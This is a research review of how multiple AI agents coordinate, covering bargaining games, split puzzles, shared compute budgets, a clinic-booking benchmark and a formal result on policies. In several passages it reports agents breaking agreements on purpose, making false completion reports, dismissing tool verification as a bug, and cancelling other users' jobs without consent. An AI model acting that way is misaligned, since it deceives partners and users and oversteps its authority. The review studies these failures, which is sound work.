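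Agents can also conflict because their instructions are incompatible. Anthropic told three instances of one model to convert the same program, each to a different programming language, without telling them about one another. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never reached a settlement, while 98 percent of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Even with shared understanding, the agents could not have satisfied all three instructions, so at best they could agree on one language or stop and ask a person.

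### Training agents to cooperate

Khatua and colleagues argue that models need training in how to work together. They repeatedly revised their prompt to address the failures they saw, but this brought only marginal gains. Some pairs of agents divided work and negotiated well without being told how, so Khatua and colleagues think rewarding successful cooperation could make these behaviours more reliable. Coding tasks suit this training because the tests supply the reward automatically. Mediratta and colleagues offer their own tasks for the same purpose.

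In August 2025, Epoch AI expected fixed roles for agents to become unnecessary, just as training had removed the need to improve models' answers with prompts like "let's think step by step". It argued that agents that know the details of a task should be better able to decide how many helpers to start and how to divide the work than someone writing a prompt in advance. Mediratta and colleagues add that simple arrangements such as taking turns won't scale, because with a hundred agents each would have to wait for 99 others.

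Better models may learn some of this without special training. GPT-5.5 pairs came much closer to the single-agent baseline than GPT-5 pairs did, and Anthropic's newer models merged far more of their work. But Anthropic concludes that greater intelligence doesn't naturally lead to coordination. Opus 4.8's 16 percent success rate on contradictory requests supports that view, although those agents didn't know they had a partner.

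Several experiments suggest that training can help. *CoEvoke* (2026) notes that ordinary records of teamwork contain few useful corrections, because one agent often approves another's work at once or the team keeps repeating the same failure. It deliberately introduced difficulties that a team could recover from, and collected 4,567 records of agents checking work, giving feedback and making repairs. With the amount of training held equal, these records raised a judging agent's success on ACPBench-Hard, a planning test, from 35.4 to 42.1 percent. Agents trained to verify software scored 7.6 to 9.4 points higher than untrained ones. The agents that did the work received no training, so the gains came from better checking.

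*CoRe-Code* (2026) trained agents in teams with fixed roles using reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. One team had separate agents for retrieving examples, planning, coding and debugging. Training only the retrieval agent or only the debugging agent improved the team's results on every coding benchmark tested. MERL's *LLawCo* describes agents that learned rules such as "wait for partner" from past failures and then worked together better in simulated physical tasks. VentureBeat reports on Google research in which agents also learned to cooperate through training instead of explicit rules.

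These results are encouraging, but none of them comes from training equal partners to change the same repository at the same time. The reward would also matter. In 15 percent of the conversations where Mediratta's agents knew each other's requests, one agent did all the work and the other withdrew. A reward based only on whether the merged code passes could reinforce that habit, which would be useless in a large project. Training agents to trust their partners more might reduce failures of expectation, but it would also make them more vulnerable to false reports like the one about the missing check.

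## Negotiating pairs that exchange information and still miss the best joint plan

Pairs of coding agents can fail for several reasons at once, including bugs and awkward merges. Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) avoided most of these in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* by having pairs of agents play a small bargaining game. A program can calculate the best joint result for each version of the game, so the researchers could measure exactly how far a pair fell short of it.

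### Two agents and a common pool

In each round, the pool holds 10 units of wood at $1 each, 10 of stone at $1.50 each and 6 of gold at $3 each, though the names of the resources vary. Each agent has $18 and can buy at most two kinds of resource. It also has three private projects that turn particular mixes of resources into points, and it can complete a project more than once. Unspent money is worth nothing.

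The agents exchange up to five messages each, then decide what to buy without seeing each other's decision. If together they ask for more of any resource than the pool holds, which Yao and colleagues call an *overdraw*, both get zero for that round. After each round, each agent learns what the other bought but not what the other earned. A game lasts four rounds.

In one scenario, the agents have these projects:

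| Agent | Needs | Points |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 stone, 1 wood | 9 |
| A | 4 wood, 1 gold | 7 |
| A | 6 wood, 3 stone | 4 |
| B | 5 wood, 1 stone | 9 |
| B | 6 stone | 3 |
| B | 5 gold | 1 |

If either agent had the whole pool, it could complete its 9-point project twice and earn 18 points. They can't both do this, because they would need 12 wood and 12 stone. If each completes its 9-point project once, they earn 18 points together. They can reach the best joint total, 19, if B buys 5 wood and 7 stone for its 9-point and 3-point projects, earning 12, and A buys 4 wood and 1 gold, earning 7. Another plan also totals 19 but gives A 18 points and B only 1.

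In a game with these projects, B proposed to take 8 wood and 2 stone and leave A with 2 wood and 8 stone. A accepted, and each would have earned 9 points. A bought the agreed amounts. B recalculated its purchase, found that 10 wood would let it complete its best project twice, and bought 10. Together they had asked for 12 wood, so both got zero.

Yao and colleagues measure how far the agents' goals conflict by dividing the best joint total by the sum of what each agent could earn with the pool to itself. Here the ratio is 19 / (18 + 18), or 0.53. They used scenarios with ratios of about 0.5 (strong conflict), 0.8 and 1.0 (no conflict).

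### What talking achieved

The researchers ran 720 games with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, pairing each model with itself and with the other two. They used only scenarios that all three models had solved alone on the first attempt when shown both agents' projects. Each model could therefore do the arithmetic, although one correct attempt doesn't show that it would succeed every time.

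Exchanging messages greatly increased what same-model pairs earned together. When their goals conflicted strongly, they earned 18 percent of the best joint total without messages and 63 percent with them. When their goals were fully compatible, messages raised the figure from 57 to 87 percent. But even with messages, these pairs found the best joint plan in only 33 percent of rounds with strong conflict and 70 percent of rounds with none. Across all pairings, agents overdrew in 25 percent of rounds with strong conflict and 7 percent of rounds with none.

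Each agent had instructions to maximise its own total, so missing the best joint plan isn't always a mistake. In the example, A has no reason to accept 7 points instead of 9 so that B can have 12. Missing the best joint plan in the compatible games is better evidence of poor coordination, because that plan also gives each agent the most it could earn alone. An overdraw is a failure in any game, since neither agent gains from it.

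Agents with conflicting goals could also have taken turns getting the better share, but they rarely did. In games that kept the same projects throughout, the agent with the higher score changed between consecutive rounds only 16 percent of the time. Still, 82 percent of games included at least one round with the best joint result.

### How the pairs went wrong

Yao and colleagues identify four recurring problems, one of which is *lost history*. In half of the games, they reset one agent's context after every round, so it had no record of earlier rounds. In those games, GPT-5 mini and Qwen found the best plan less often, by about 6 and 8 percentage points. Sonnet did slightly better with resets, possibly because it tended to use more of its allotted messages.

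A pair's history could also worsen its results through *anchoring*, in which agents stick to an early plan. Pairs almost never repeated an allocation that had caused an overdraw, but they repeated 29 percent of those that had merely fallen short of the best one. Because agents don't learn what their partner earned, some pairs may not have realised that they could do better. Agents also tended to propose specific amounts in their first message, before they knew anything about their partner's projects. In opening rounds, partners followed about a fifth of these proposals exactly.

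In 12.5 percent of rounds, the agents bought equal amounts of a resource, and about half of these equal splits did worse than the best plan. In one game, an agent explained that 6 units of stone would let it complete a project twice for 18 points, but the pair settled on 5 each as a "middle ground".

The fourth problem is that agents lose track of what a term or a commitment refers to. Both agents' projects are labelled project_a, project_b and project_c, but the projects differ. In one game, an agent insisted that project_c needed 2 stone, and its partner insisted that it needed 5 gold and 1 wood. Each was describing its own project correctly and took the other's description for an error. *From Apology to Action* (2026) reports a similar confusion with newer models, in which a Claude agent in a repeated game called it "cooperation" when both players chose the uncooperative option.

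B's purchase of 10 wood is Yao and colleagues' main example of a lost commitment. They point out that B's private reasoning before the purchase doesn't mention its own proposal, though it does recall roughly how much stone A had discussed taking. B therefore seems to have used part of the conversation but neglected the amount of wood it had promised to leave. The promise was in its context, so this is a case of underweighting. A model labelled all the rounds and found a broken commitment in 42 percent of rounds with an overdraw and 7 percent of rounds with the best joint result. Its labels for broken commitments agreed fairly well with human labels (κ = 0.63).

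Some agents may break agreements on purpose. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded agents' private plans before the agents announced what they would do. In the conditions with the most deception, agents had already planned to break over 90 percent of the announcements they broke. B doesn't fit this pattern well, because its reasoning suggests it meant its proposal at the time. Another of Yao and colleagues' examples looks more opportunistic. A Qwen agent agreed to take 6 of the 10 units of stone and leave 4 for its partner, then took all 10 and told the partner to focus on wood "and the remaining stone". Yao and colleagues acknowledge they haven't fully separated failures of understanding from deliberate defection.

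### Telling both agents everything in advance

If agents miss the best plan because they don't know each other's needs, telling them those needs should let them reach it. Yao and colleagues tested this in 120 more games between Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini. Before any messages were sent, each agent's instructions included the specifications of both agents' projects. The agents still exchanged messages and decided separately.

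| | Ordinary games | Full transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds with an overdraw | 12.3% | 8.1% |
| Share of best joint total earned | 79.6% | 85.3% |
| Rounds with the best joint plan | 52.9% | 50.0% |
| Equal splits with a worse result | 5.0% | 1.7% |
| Repeating an allocation that fell short | 23.1% | 46.7% |
| Incompatible beliefs about the task | 37.5% | 1.0% |
| Broken commitments | 14.8% | 13.8% |

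The agents earned more, mostly because they overdrew less often, but they found the best plan no more often than before. When their goals were compatible, they found it slightly less often, in 64 percent of rounds, down from 69. In games with strong conflict and a constant partner, they earned 89 percent of the best joint total but reached the best plan in only 24 percent of rounds. They apparently got better at finding a safe plan and then kept to it.

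Transparency almost eliminated incompatible beliefs, such as the dispute over project_c, and removed most of the bad equal splits. These problems evidently came from missing information. Broken commitments hardly changed, as one would expect if agents neglect promises already in their contexts. Anchoring doubled, so knowing more about each other's projects didn't lead the agents to reconsider an early plan.

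Full disclosure may still help pairs find the best plan. In a trial of 12 games that also disclosed each agent's reward function, pairs found the best plan in 65 percent of rounds. Yao and colleagues take this to mean that agents need to know each other's incentives as well as each other's resource needs. If the main condition didn't make the incentives clear, it wasn't a complete test of disclosure. The trial is too small to establish whether full disclosure helps.

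Newer models respond differently to learning a partner's exact values. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents trade two resources that each agent valued differently, and told each one to maximise its own gain. In one condition, agents knew only which resource their partner preferred, and in another they knew their partner's exact values. Knowing the exact values reduced the total gains of GPT-6 Sol pairs from 98 to 91 percent of the maximum, but raised those of Claude Sonnet 5 pairs from 72 to 86 percent.

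Exact values help an agent find a good trade, but they also let it judge how far it can push its partner. Given exact values, GPT-6 Sol agents more often made counteroffers that increased their own gain and reduced the total. With ten resources instead of two, good trades were harder to find, and exact values helped nine of the ten models tested. A mediator given all the values and told to maximise the total came close to the best possible result. As in the single-agent check in Yao and colleagues' experiment, one model had all the information and a joint goal.

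### Mixed pairs collided less often

When goals conflicted strongly, pairs of different models generally earned more than pairs of the same model in Yao and colleagues' experiment.

| Pair (strong conflict) | Overdrawn rounds | Share of best joint total | Rounds with best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini with itself | 22.7% | 68.2% | 38.4% |
| Sonnet 4.5 with itself | 30.0% | 63.7% | 27.5% |
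| Qwen 3.5 Flash with itself | 38.8% | 56.8% | 32.5% |
| Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini | 10.6% | 79.8% | 34.4% |
| GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash | 16.9% | 74.0% | 31.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash and Sonnet 4.5 | 29.4% | 63.8% | 21.9% |

The mixed pairs' advantage came from avoiding overdraws. They were no better at finding the best plan, and none of them found it as often as two copies of GPT-5 mini did. Mixed pairs may overdraw less because copies of a model tend to choose the same resource at the same time, much as 18 of Anthropic's 30 agents chose the same branch name. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) fits this explanation. Without any communication, copies of a model coordinated well in most two-player games, but copies of openly available models did badly when success required them to choose different actions. Copies of a model may also make the same mistakes (correlated errors), which is a separate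 problem.

The advantage shrank as goals became more compatible, and having a weaker partner then made more difference. With no conflict, GPT-5 mini earned 94 percent of the best possible total when paired with itself and 87 percent when paired with Qwen. Mixing models also carries another risk. Shi and colleagues found that some models treated an announcement as binding while others did not, which produced lasting differences in what they earned.

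### The cost of splitting a puzzle between two agents

Selfish bargaining can't explain failures in tasks where both agents want the same thing. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, tested 11 models on 32 such tasks, including mazes, family trees and scheduling problems. They split each task into two partial views, neither enough to solve it alone, and gave one to each of two copies of a model. The copies could exchange messages until one of them ended the conversation with an answer.

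The *collaboration tax* is the score of one agent with the complete puzzle minus the score of the pair. Scores run from 0 to 1. Sun and colleagues also tested one agent that had to combine both partial views itself.

| Type of puzzle | One agent, complete puzzle | One agent, both partial views | Two agents, one view each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.426 |
| Relations | 0.897 | 0.869 | 0.697 |
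| Constraints | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.738 |

On average, pairs scored 28 percent lower than a single agent. The loss was 44 percent on spatial puzzles, 24 percent on puzzles about relations and 15 percent on constraint puzzles. The middle column shows that one agent could combine the views fairly easily. At least four-fifths of the loss arose only when two agents had to combine them through conversation.

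To find out where the conversations failed, Sun and colleagues checked each one for four stages:

- **Sourced claims.** Every claim should come from something in one of the two views. On a street map, a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent listed walls with the rows and columns swapped. Its partner corrected other coordinates but not the walls, and they agreed on a route based on a map that didn't exist.
- **Questions.** At least one agent should ask the other for a specific fact. Two GPT-4o mini agents solving a logic puzzle took turns announcing clues but never asked for one, and got 1 of 12 answers right.
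- **Integration.** Before proposing an answer, an agent should write out the combined facts from both views. Two DeepSeek-V4-Pro agents in a maze agreed on a first move without doing this, and one of them then ended the conversation.
- **Recomputation by the receiver.** The agent that receives an answer should work through it again. In another maze, a DeepSeek agent drew a combined map with a wall on a square, then described the same square as open. It ended the conversation in that message, so its partner had no chance to notice.

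Successful pairs completed each stage more often than unsuccessful ones. Integration was the strongest single predictor of the size of the loss. It mattered most on spatial puzzles, where one wrong step makes the rest of the route wrong. But the stages often failed together, and integration never failed alone, so the correlation doesn't show that failed integration caused the loss.

Sun and colleagues tested new instructions that told agents to cite their sources, ask a question, write out the combined facts and recompute the answer. Together, these instructions recovered about 38 percent of the loss. Recovery was still 36 percent without the instruction to write out the combined facts, but it fell to 18 percent without the instruction to ask a question and to 10 percent without the instruction to recompute. These estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that the best sign of a failing conversation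 may not be the most useful thing to change.

More capable models lost less of their single-agent score when working in pairs. The weakest lost about half, while two GPT-5 agents averaged 0.93, compared with 0.99 for a single GPT-5 agent given the complete puzzles. Current leading models may lose very little on puzzles like these. Pairing a strong model with a weak one gave better results than averaging their abilities would suggest. Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.35, but one copy working with GPT-5 scored between 0.71 and 0.76, depending on which model went first.

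### When two agents agree against the evidence

Recomputing an answer helps only if the agents act on the result. *PARLEY* (Hernandez and Wilson, 2026) describes a pair that used a tool to check its work and rejected the result. Both agents could see a grid of nine squares and the pattern they had to reproduce, but one could place only crosses and the other only circles. When the tool reported one remaining difference, both agents declared that the grids matched perfectly and blamed an error in the verification system. The AI Village agents similarly mistook their own errors for software bugs.

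Hernandez and Wilson ran 400 conversations between GPT-4o agents on four kinds of puzzle, and the pairs succeeded in 60.5 percent of them. The agents could see the tool's report, so they didn't need more information, but they failed to use feedback in 78.5 percent of the unsuccessful conversations and 21.5 percent of the successful ones. In one case, an agent submitted a sequence of symbols, learned that two were wrong, tried another sequence and then resubmitted the first.

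Verification errors, which include the dispute with the checking tool, were more common in successful conversations than in failed ones. Many pairs recovered from them. Instructions to trust tool results, process all feedback and change a failing strategy raised the average success rate to 70.5 percent. GPT-4o is an old model, so these rates are weak evidence about current agents.

Teams can even perform worse when they talk than when they don't. In *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue*, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür (2026) used PARTNR, a benchmark in which a simulated robot and a simulated person do household tasks together. Each was controlled by a separate instance of a language model, and each began in a different room, and started out knowing only about what it could see.

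With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, silent agents chose the same action on the same object in 94 percent of the steps at which both made a decision. Messages reduced this to under 2 percent, but the share of tasks completed fell from 71 to 53 percent. Sending a message used up a turn, so the researchers also tried letting agents send one with each action. The agents then wrote more than three times as many messages, and the completion rate fell further, to 41 percent. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large also completed fewer tasks when they could talk.

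The problem seems to have been the content of the messages. Between 60 and 69 percent of the references to objects, rooms and furniture were to things neither agent had yet observed. Some of these may have been reasonable plans based on the task description, but others were false reports. In one task, the agents had to move a kettle, a lamp and a backpack to the entryway, then put them all on a chair in the dining room. The robot immediately said it had moved the kettle, and its partner, which had just failed to find a kettle, confirmed that this part was complete.

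The robot then admitted that it didn't know where the kettle was, and its partner "corrected" it by repeating that the job was done. They gave up on the lamp and the backpack, then reported putting the kettle on a chair. They completed none of the task, whereas silent agents had completed 83 percent. Silent agents often waste effort by doing the same thing, but a false report from a partner can't make them stop work early. That probably explains how conflict and success could fall at the same time.

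### Are these games too artificial?

None of these experiments closely resembles ordinary work. People at work who discover they have ordered too much wood can usually change the order, but Yao and colleagues' agents lose everything for the round. Real partners may also have unequal power, more time to talk and goals that nobody can express in points. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their puzzles don't directly correspond to jobs such as editing code together, where the feedback is much less structured.

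Yao and colleagues' study also has no human comparison, so it can't show that agents are worse than people at this game. People split things equally and accept good-enough offers too. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people and language models in a different bargaining game. People made concessions out of fairness, while language models bargained cautiously and accepted most offers, differences that similar total gains could hide.

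It's hard to tell a good agreement from a merely plausible one without a known best answer. In business simulations, agents nearly always reach a deal, but its quality varies. In the supply-chain negotiations of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), they agreed 97 percent of the time and achieved 91 percent of the possible gains. Agents in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) agreed on 159 of 162 contracts. The contracts were fairly efficient when nothing was uncertain, but in one highly uncertain setting only three of nine pairings produced contracts that benefited both sides. On the 160 commercial tasks in *From Chats to Markets* (2026), Claude reached the most efficient outcomes 21 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 14.5 percent of the time.

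The same kinds of failure appear in work that wasn't designed as a game. CooperBench's coding agents, for example, broke promises and ignored plans. Sun and colleagues suggest applying their four stages to such work by having an agent name the file or test run behind a claim, ask what a partner's function returns instead of guessing from its name, write down how the changes fit together before editing, and repeat its partner's reasoning before approving the result. They expect the stages to carry over, but not the order of importance they found in puzzles.

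These losses are hard to measure outside a game. In December 2025, about seventy people let Claude agents trade their belongings in Project Deal, an Anthropic experiment described by Erdogan and colleagues. The agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total, and the owners then exchanged the goods. The number of deals doesn't show whether a different set of trades would have left the owners better off.

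## Teams that can see a shared budget or patient record and still mishandle it

Agents at work often share a dashboard, a calendar or a set of records, and they increasingly act for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares two ways of serving several people who compete for one resource. Either one agent, the *coordinator*, handles everyone's requests, or each person has their own agent.

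The researchers built 77 scenarios in four settings: a computing budget for researchers, an outpatient clinic, group food orders and bookings, and a queue of code changes awaiting release. Each request is easy for current models, but there are never enough resources to satisfy them all. Agents in a *peer-to-peer team* can message one another, while those in a *silent team* can't. The researchers usually ran each scenario 20 times per model and arrangement. They worked within Anthropic's fellowship programme and plan to release 74 of the scenarios as a benchmark called MAMUBench.

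The coordinator outperformed the peer-to-peer team in all four settings, but for different reasons.

### A computing budget that nobody rations

In the first setting, 4, 8 or 16 researchers each have an agent and a set of overnight jobs. In one scenario, four researchers' jobs need 288 million tokens, but the shared budget is 100 million. Nadia has 40 tests that executives need for a launch decision on Monday. Viktor has ten experiments for a paper, and the later ones matter less. Omar has 40 routine checks, and Rosa has a job that she says can wait until Friday. A dashboard shows all the jobs, how many tokens each has used and how many are left in the budget. Any agent can pause or cancel any job.

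The jobs start automatically, so they use up the budget even if the agents do nothing. At their planned speeds, they would exhaust it in a little over five hours, but most of them need fifteen hours to finish, so there would be almost no results by morning. If someone cancelled Omar's and Rosa's jobs and half of Viktor's early on, all of Nadia's tests and five of Viktor's experiments could finish using 99 million tokens.

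Paliskara and colleagues scored each run by the value of the finished jobs, as a percentage of the best possible plan.

| Model | Coordinator | Peer-to-peer team | Silent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

As peer-to-peer teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that took any action fell from 66 to 10 percent with Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 25 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol. The larger teams also had different scenarios, so size may not explain the whole drop. They scored lower too, and their lower scores were associated with less participation, later starts and, above all, more tokens spent on jobs that never finished.

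Any agent that opened the dashboard could see the shortage and tell, without asking the others, that somebody had to cut something. The dashboard didn't show how much each job mattered, because each user had explained that only to their own agent, so an agent had to ask the others before it could rank the jobs. An inactive agent may never have opened the dashboard, or it may have seen the shortage and left it to others.

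GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Another model judged whether there had been consent, and the researchers didn't check its judgments against people's. Runs in which agents did this usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario.

### Adding a team lead

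Paliskara and colleagues then gave the Claude teams a lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. In one version only the lead could change jobs, and in another it just gave advice. Both versions raised the score at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. In teams of four and eight, a lead told to rank jobs strictly by value also beat the coordinator.

That last comparison isn't quite fair. Every lead had instructions to spend the budget "where it does the most good per token" and not to aim for equal shares, while the coordinator's instructions ended with "Do your best for everyone." A coordinator with the lead's instructions might also have done better. The improvement over teams without a lead is more convincing and suggests that those teams lacked an agent responsible for the whole budget.

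A lead also has to know what to prioritise. In the code-change setting, four users each want a fix merged before a release deadline, and there isn't enough time to test all four. Peer-to-peer teams achieved about 80 percent of the best possible value and coordinators about 92 percent. In the hardest of the three scenarios, adding a lead without further guidance lowered the Opus 5 team's score from 65 to 38 percent, while telling the agents the release manager's order of priority, without adding a lead, raised it to 97 percent. For Sonnet 5, the order alone raised the score only from 55 to 67 percent, but adding an instruction to drop the last item brought it to 95 percent. The figures for these added instructions come from only four or five runs per scenario.

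### A clinic with no free appointments

At the clinic, between 17 and 52 agents each act for one caller during a busy morning. Some callers need a same-day appointment for medical reasons, but the calendar is full. To fit one in, an agent has to move a patient with a routine appointment, find that patient a new time and tell them. A case counts as a success only if the urgent patient gets a booking before the deadline and the displaced patient gets a new one. All the agents can use the calendar, the patients' charts and a shared system of notes.

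One patient, Dennis Ashfold, is 77 and takes warfarin, a blood thinner. An emergency dentist has just put him on metronidazole, an antibiotic that can strengthen warfarin's effect. According to his chart, he needs a blood test on the day he starts any medicine that interacts with warfarin.

Each scenario has two versions. In the *assembled* version, Dennis rings at eight o'clock and explains all this himself. In the *scattered* version, he asks only to move next week's routine test. At 9:16 his daughter rings about her inhaler, reaches a different agent, and mentions in passing that her father has started metronidazole. If an agent calls Dennis back to ask about his medicines, he says that the dentist gave him some tablets but that he would have to fetch the box to read the name.

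The table gives the success rates of coordinators and peer-to-peer teams.

| Model | Assembled, coordinator | Assembled, team | Scattered, coordinator | Scattered, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.3% | 71.1% | 84.6% | 70.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.7% | 85.2% | 59.6% | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.8% | 92.8% | 92.6% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.9% | 89.6% | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 92.1% | 82.5% | 76.3% | 67.9% |

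Scattering the facts made almost no difference to Opus 5, whose teams were about as far behind the coordinator when every patient told one agent everything. GPT-5.6 Sol's coordinator coped well with scattered facts, but its teams' scores fell by 36 points, as one would expect if they communicated poorly. Sonnet 5 had trouble even as a coordinator, which suggests that it often failed to connect the facts when they were all in one context.

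While developing the scenarios, the researchers selected ones that a Sonnet 5 coordinator could handle about 80 percent of the time. They wanted tasks that a single agent could do, but selecting them this way may have somewhat favored coordinators in the comparison.

### What the agents knew about the patients they missed

For the scattered scenarios, Paliskara and colleagues traced which agents had received the facts that made each patient urgent. In 80 percent of the cases where Opus 5 teams failed to book a patient in time, at least one agent had all of these facts by the end of the morning. In 57 percent, the agent that last acted on the patient's case had all of them when it acted. The table breaks down the missed patients this way.

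| Patients missed in the scattered scenarios | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Number missed, out of 4,180 | 1,034 | 2,297 |
| The acting agent had every fact at its last action | 57% | 38% |
| An agent had every fact by the end, but the acting agent didn't at its last action | 22% | 9% |
| No agent ever had every fact | 21% | 53% |

The 57 percent is the better measure of underweighted facts because the 80 percent includes facts that arrived too late or reached an agent that wasn't handling the patient. Even by this stricter measure, an agent had all the necessary facts for most of the patients Opus 5 missed and still didn't book them.

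The researchers' counts imply that in Opus 5 teams, the acting agent had every fact for about 69 percent of the patients booked in time and 57 percent of those missed. That difference is small, so having the facts evidently did little to determine who got an appointment. For Sonnet 5 teams, the figures are about 86 and 38 percent. These teams usually booked patients when the acting agent had every fact, and the agent lacked at least one fact for more than half of the patients they missed. Missing information therefore seems to have been Sonnet 5's main problem, although its teams also missed many patients for whom the agent had every fact.

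Opus 5 teams gave an appointment on a later day to 57 percent of the urgent patients they missed in the scattered scenarios and 75 percent in the assembled ones. They booked an open slot rather than moving a routine appointment. Sonnet 5 teams more often offered an alternative, such as a place on the waiting list, self-care advice or the emergency department.

Some of this caution is understandable. An office memo told agents to move routine patients when someone was sicker, but under the clinic's written procedure, clinical escalation was the nurses' job. An agent could conclude from the two together that it should leave the calendar alone. That mistake would be closer to misreading the manager's ambiguous sentence about the release, as another agent did, than to overlooking a plain fact.

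### Silent teams and stricter instructions

Messages didn't help most of the clinic teams. In the runs that both kinds of team completed, averaged over both versions, Opus 5 succeeded with 81 percent of patients in silent teams and 69.5 percent in teams that could send messages. Qwen3.8-Max also did better without messages, by about four points. Only GPT-5.6 Terra did clearly worse without them, partly because some of its silent agents stopped responding.

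Silent teams could still leave notes on a patient's chart, so they could share facts without sending messages. Silent teams did terribly in the computing-budget setting, which had no such notes. But the notes can't explain why the silent Opus 5 team did better than the one that could send messages, because both teams had them. Messages may have delayed bookings or led agents to wait for one another. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür's household agents also finished more tasks when they couldn't talk, though in that case false reports caused the trouble.

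Paliskara and colleagues next tried adding rules to the agents' instructions. The most effective set had three:

- Don't settle for an alternative to a same-day visit without first checking the chart again and looking at today's booked appointments for a routine one to move.
- Act on information about a patient even if it comes from another caller, and look up that patient's record under the family name.
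- Book the urgent patient before doing anything else, including messaging other agents.

With these rules, the success rate across all 24 scenarios rose from 70.5 to 95.3 percent for Opus 5 and from 65.3 to 91.8 percent for Sonnet 5. Both teams did better than their coordinators, which had reached 84.3 and 74.2 percent. However, the coordinators didn't get the new rules, so it is unknown whether a team would beat a coordinator that had them.

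The two models needed different rules. Three sets of rules raised Opus 5's score to between 93.8 and 95.4 percent, and all three included the rule about same-day visits. For Sonnet 5, replacing the rule about other callers with one against repeated searching lowered the score from 91.8 to 82.9 percent. This fits the earlier diagnosis that Opus 5 mostly needed to act on facts it had, while Sonnet 5 also needed to bring them together.

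The rules are very specific, though. The one about same-day visits nearly states the correct answer, and someone had to study the failures before writing it. A clinic with a different weakness would need different rules.

### Messages sent but not yet received

The setting with food orders and bookings produced a more mechanical failure. In one scenario, four colleagues share a delivery order with a $92 limit. Darius has coeliac disease, but his notes ask the team not to spend its budget on the restaurant with the certified gluten-free menu for his sake, and say that two gluten-free side dishes from another restaurant will do. An order that follows his request and feeds everyone else properly costs $91.90. The team succeeds if the final order does what he asked.

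Coordinators running Opus 5 honoured requests of this kind 88 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for peer-to-peer teams. For Sonnet 5 the figures were 75 and 37 percent. In at least 94 percent of the orders and bookings that teams completed, someone had sent the request to the confirming agent, or that agent belonged to the person who made the request. But the request was in the agent's context at the moment of confirmation only 47 to 67 percent of the time, depending on the model. Messages arrived as a new turn, so an agent could place the order while a message was still waiting.

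Many of these agents didn't yet know about the request, though someone reading a log of sent messages would think they did. Teams honoured the request 56 to 68 percent of the time when it was in context and 19 to 36 percent of the time when it wasn't. Late delivery therefore explains part of the problem, but agents also neglected many requests they had received.

Paliskara and colleagues reran failed attempts by the Claude teams with several remedies.

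| Failed attempts rerun with | Opus 5, request honoured | Sonnet 5, request honoured |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead may confirm the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| No confirmation until the agent has read its messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |
| The same check, plus notes on each item and approval from each person's agent | 78.9% | 72.0% |

Many failures disappeared without any remedy because the agents' behaviour varies from run to run, so the remedies should be compared with the first row. Having a lead agent didn't help here. The check on unread messages worked much better. It didn't depend on an agent remembering to look, because the software blocked the order until the messages were in the agent's context.

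Putting house rules in the agents' instructions had a weaker effect. The rules told agents, among other things, not to change another person's items without first hearing from that person's agent. In fresh runs, the share of requests that were honoured rose from 44 to 58 percent for Opus 5 and from 37 to 61 percent for Sonnet 5. Yet even with this rule in their contexts, agents still made over 90 percent of the harmful changes to other people's items before receiving any message from the owner's agent.

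### When no policy can always be right

Some failures are unavoidable because nothing an agent can see distinguishes one situation from another. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, gives an exact condition for this. Let *x* be a possible situation, Ω(*x*) everything the agent observes in it, and *C*(*x*) the set of actions that are valid in it. A policy π chooses an action from the observation alone. The theorem says:

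There is a policy that is valid in every situation if and only if, for each observation *y*, at least one action is valid in all the situations that produce *y*.

Dennis's first call in the scattered version shows why. He has started the antibiotic in situation *x*₁ but not in *x*₂, and he says the same thing in both, so Ω(*x*₁) = Ω(*x*₂) = *y*. Suppose the agent must decide at once. The only valid action in *x*₁ is to book a test for today. In *x*₂ it is to move next week's test, because displacing another patient without a medical reason would break the clinic's rules.

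The policy receives only *y*, so it chooses the same action π(*y*) in both situations. That action is valid in both only if it belongs to both *C*(*x*₁) and *C*(*x*₂). These sets have no member in common, so every policy chooses an invalid action in at least one of the two situations. Conversely, if some action *a* belonged to both sets, the policy could choose π(*y*) = *a*, which would be valid in both situations. The same reasoning applies to any number of situations that share an observation, and to each observation separately.

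Guessing at random doesn't get around this. If the agent books a test for today with probability *p*, it is right with probability *p* in *x*₁ and at most 1 − *p* in *x*₂, so in at least one of the two situations its chance of being right is no more than a half. With *k* look-alike situations that all need different actions, no policy can guarantee a success rate above 1/*k*.

Discussion doesn't help if no agent can tell *x*₁ from *x*₂. Each agent's first message depends only on what it has observed, so it is the same in both situations. The second round of messages depends on those observations and the first round, so it is the same too, and so on until the final action. The agents can exchange any number of plans and criticisms without learning whether Dennis has started the antibiotic.

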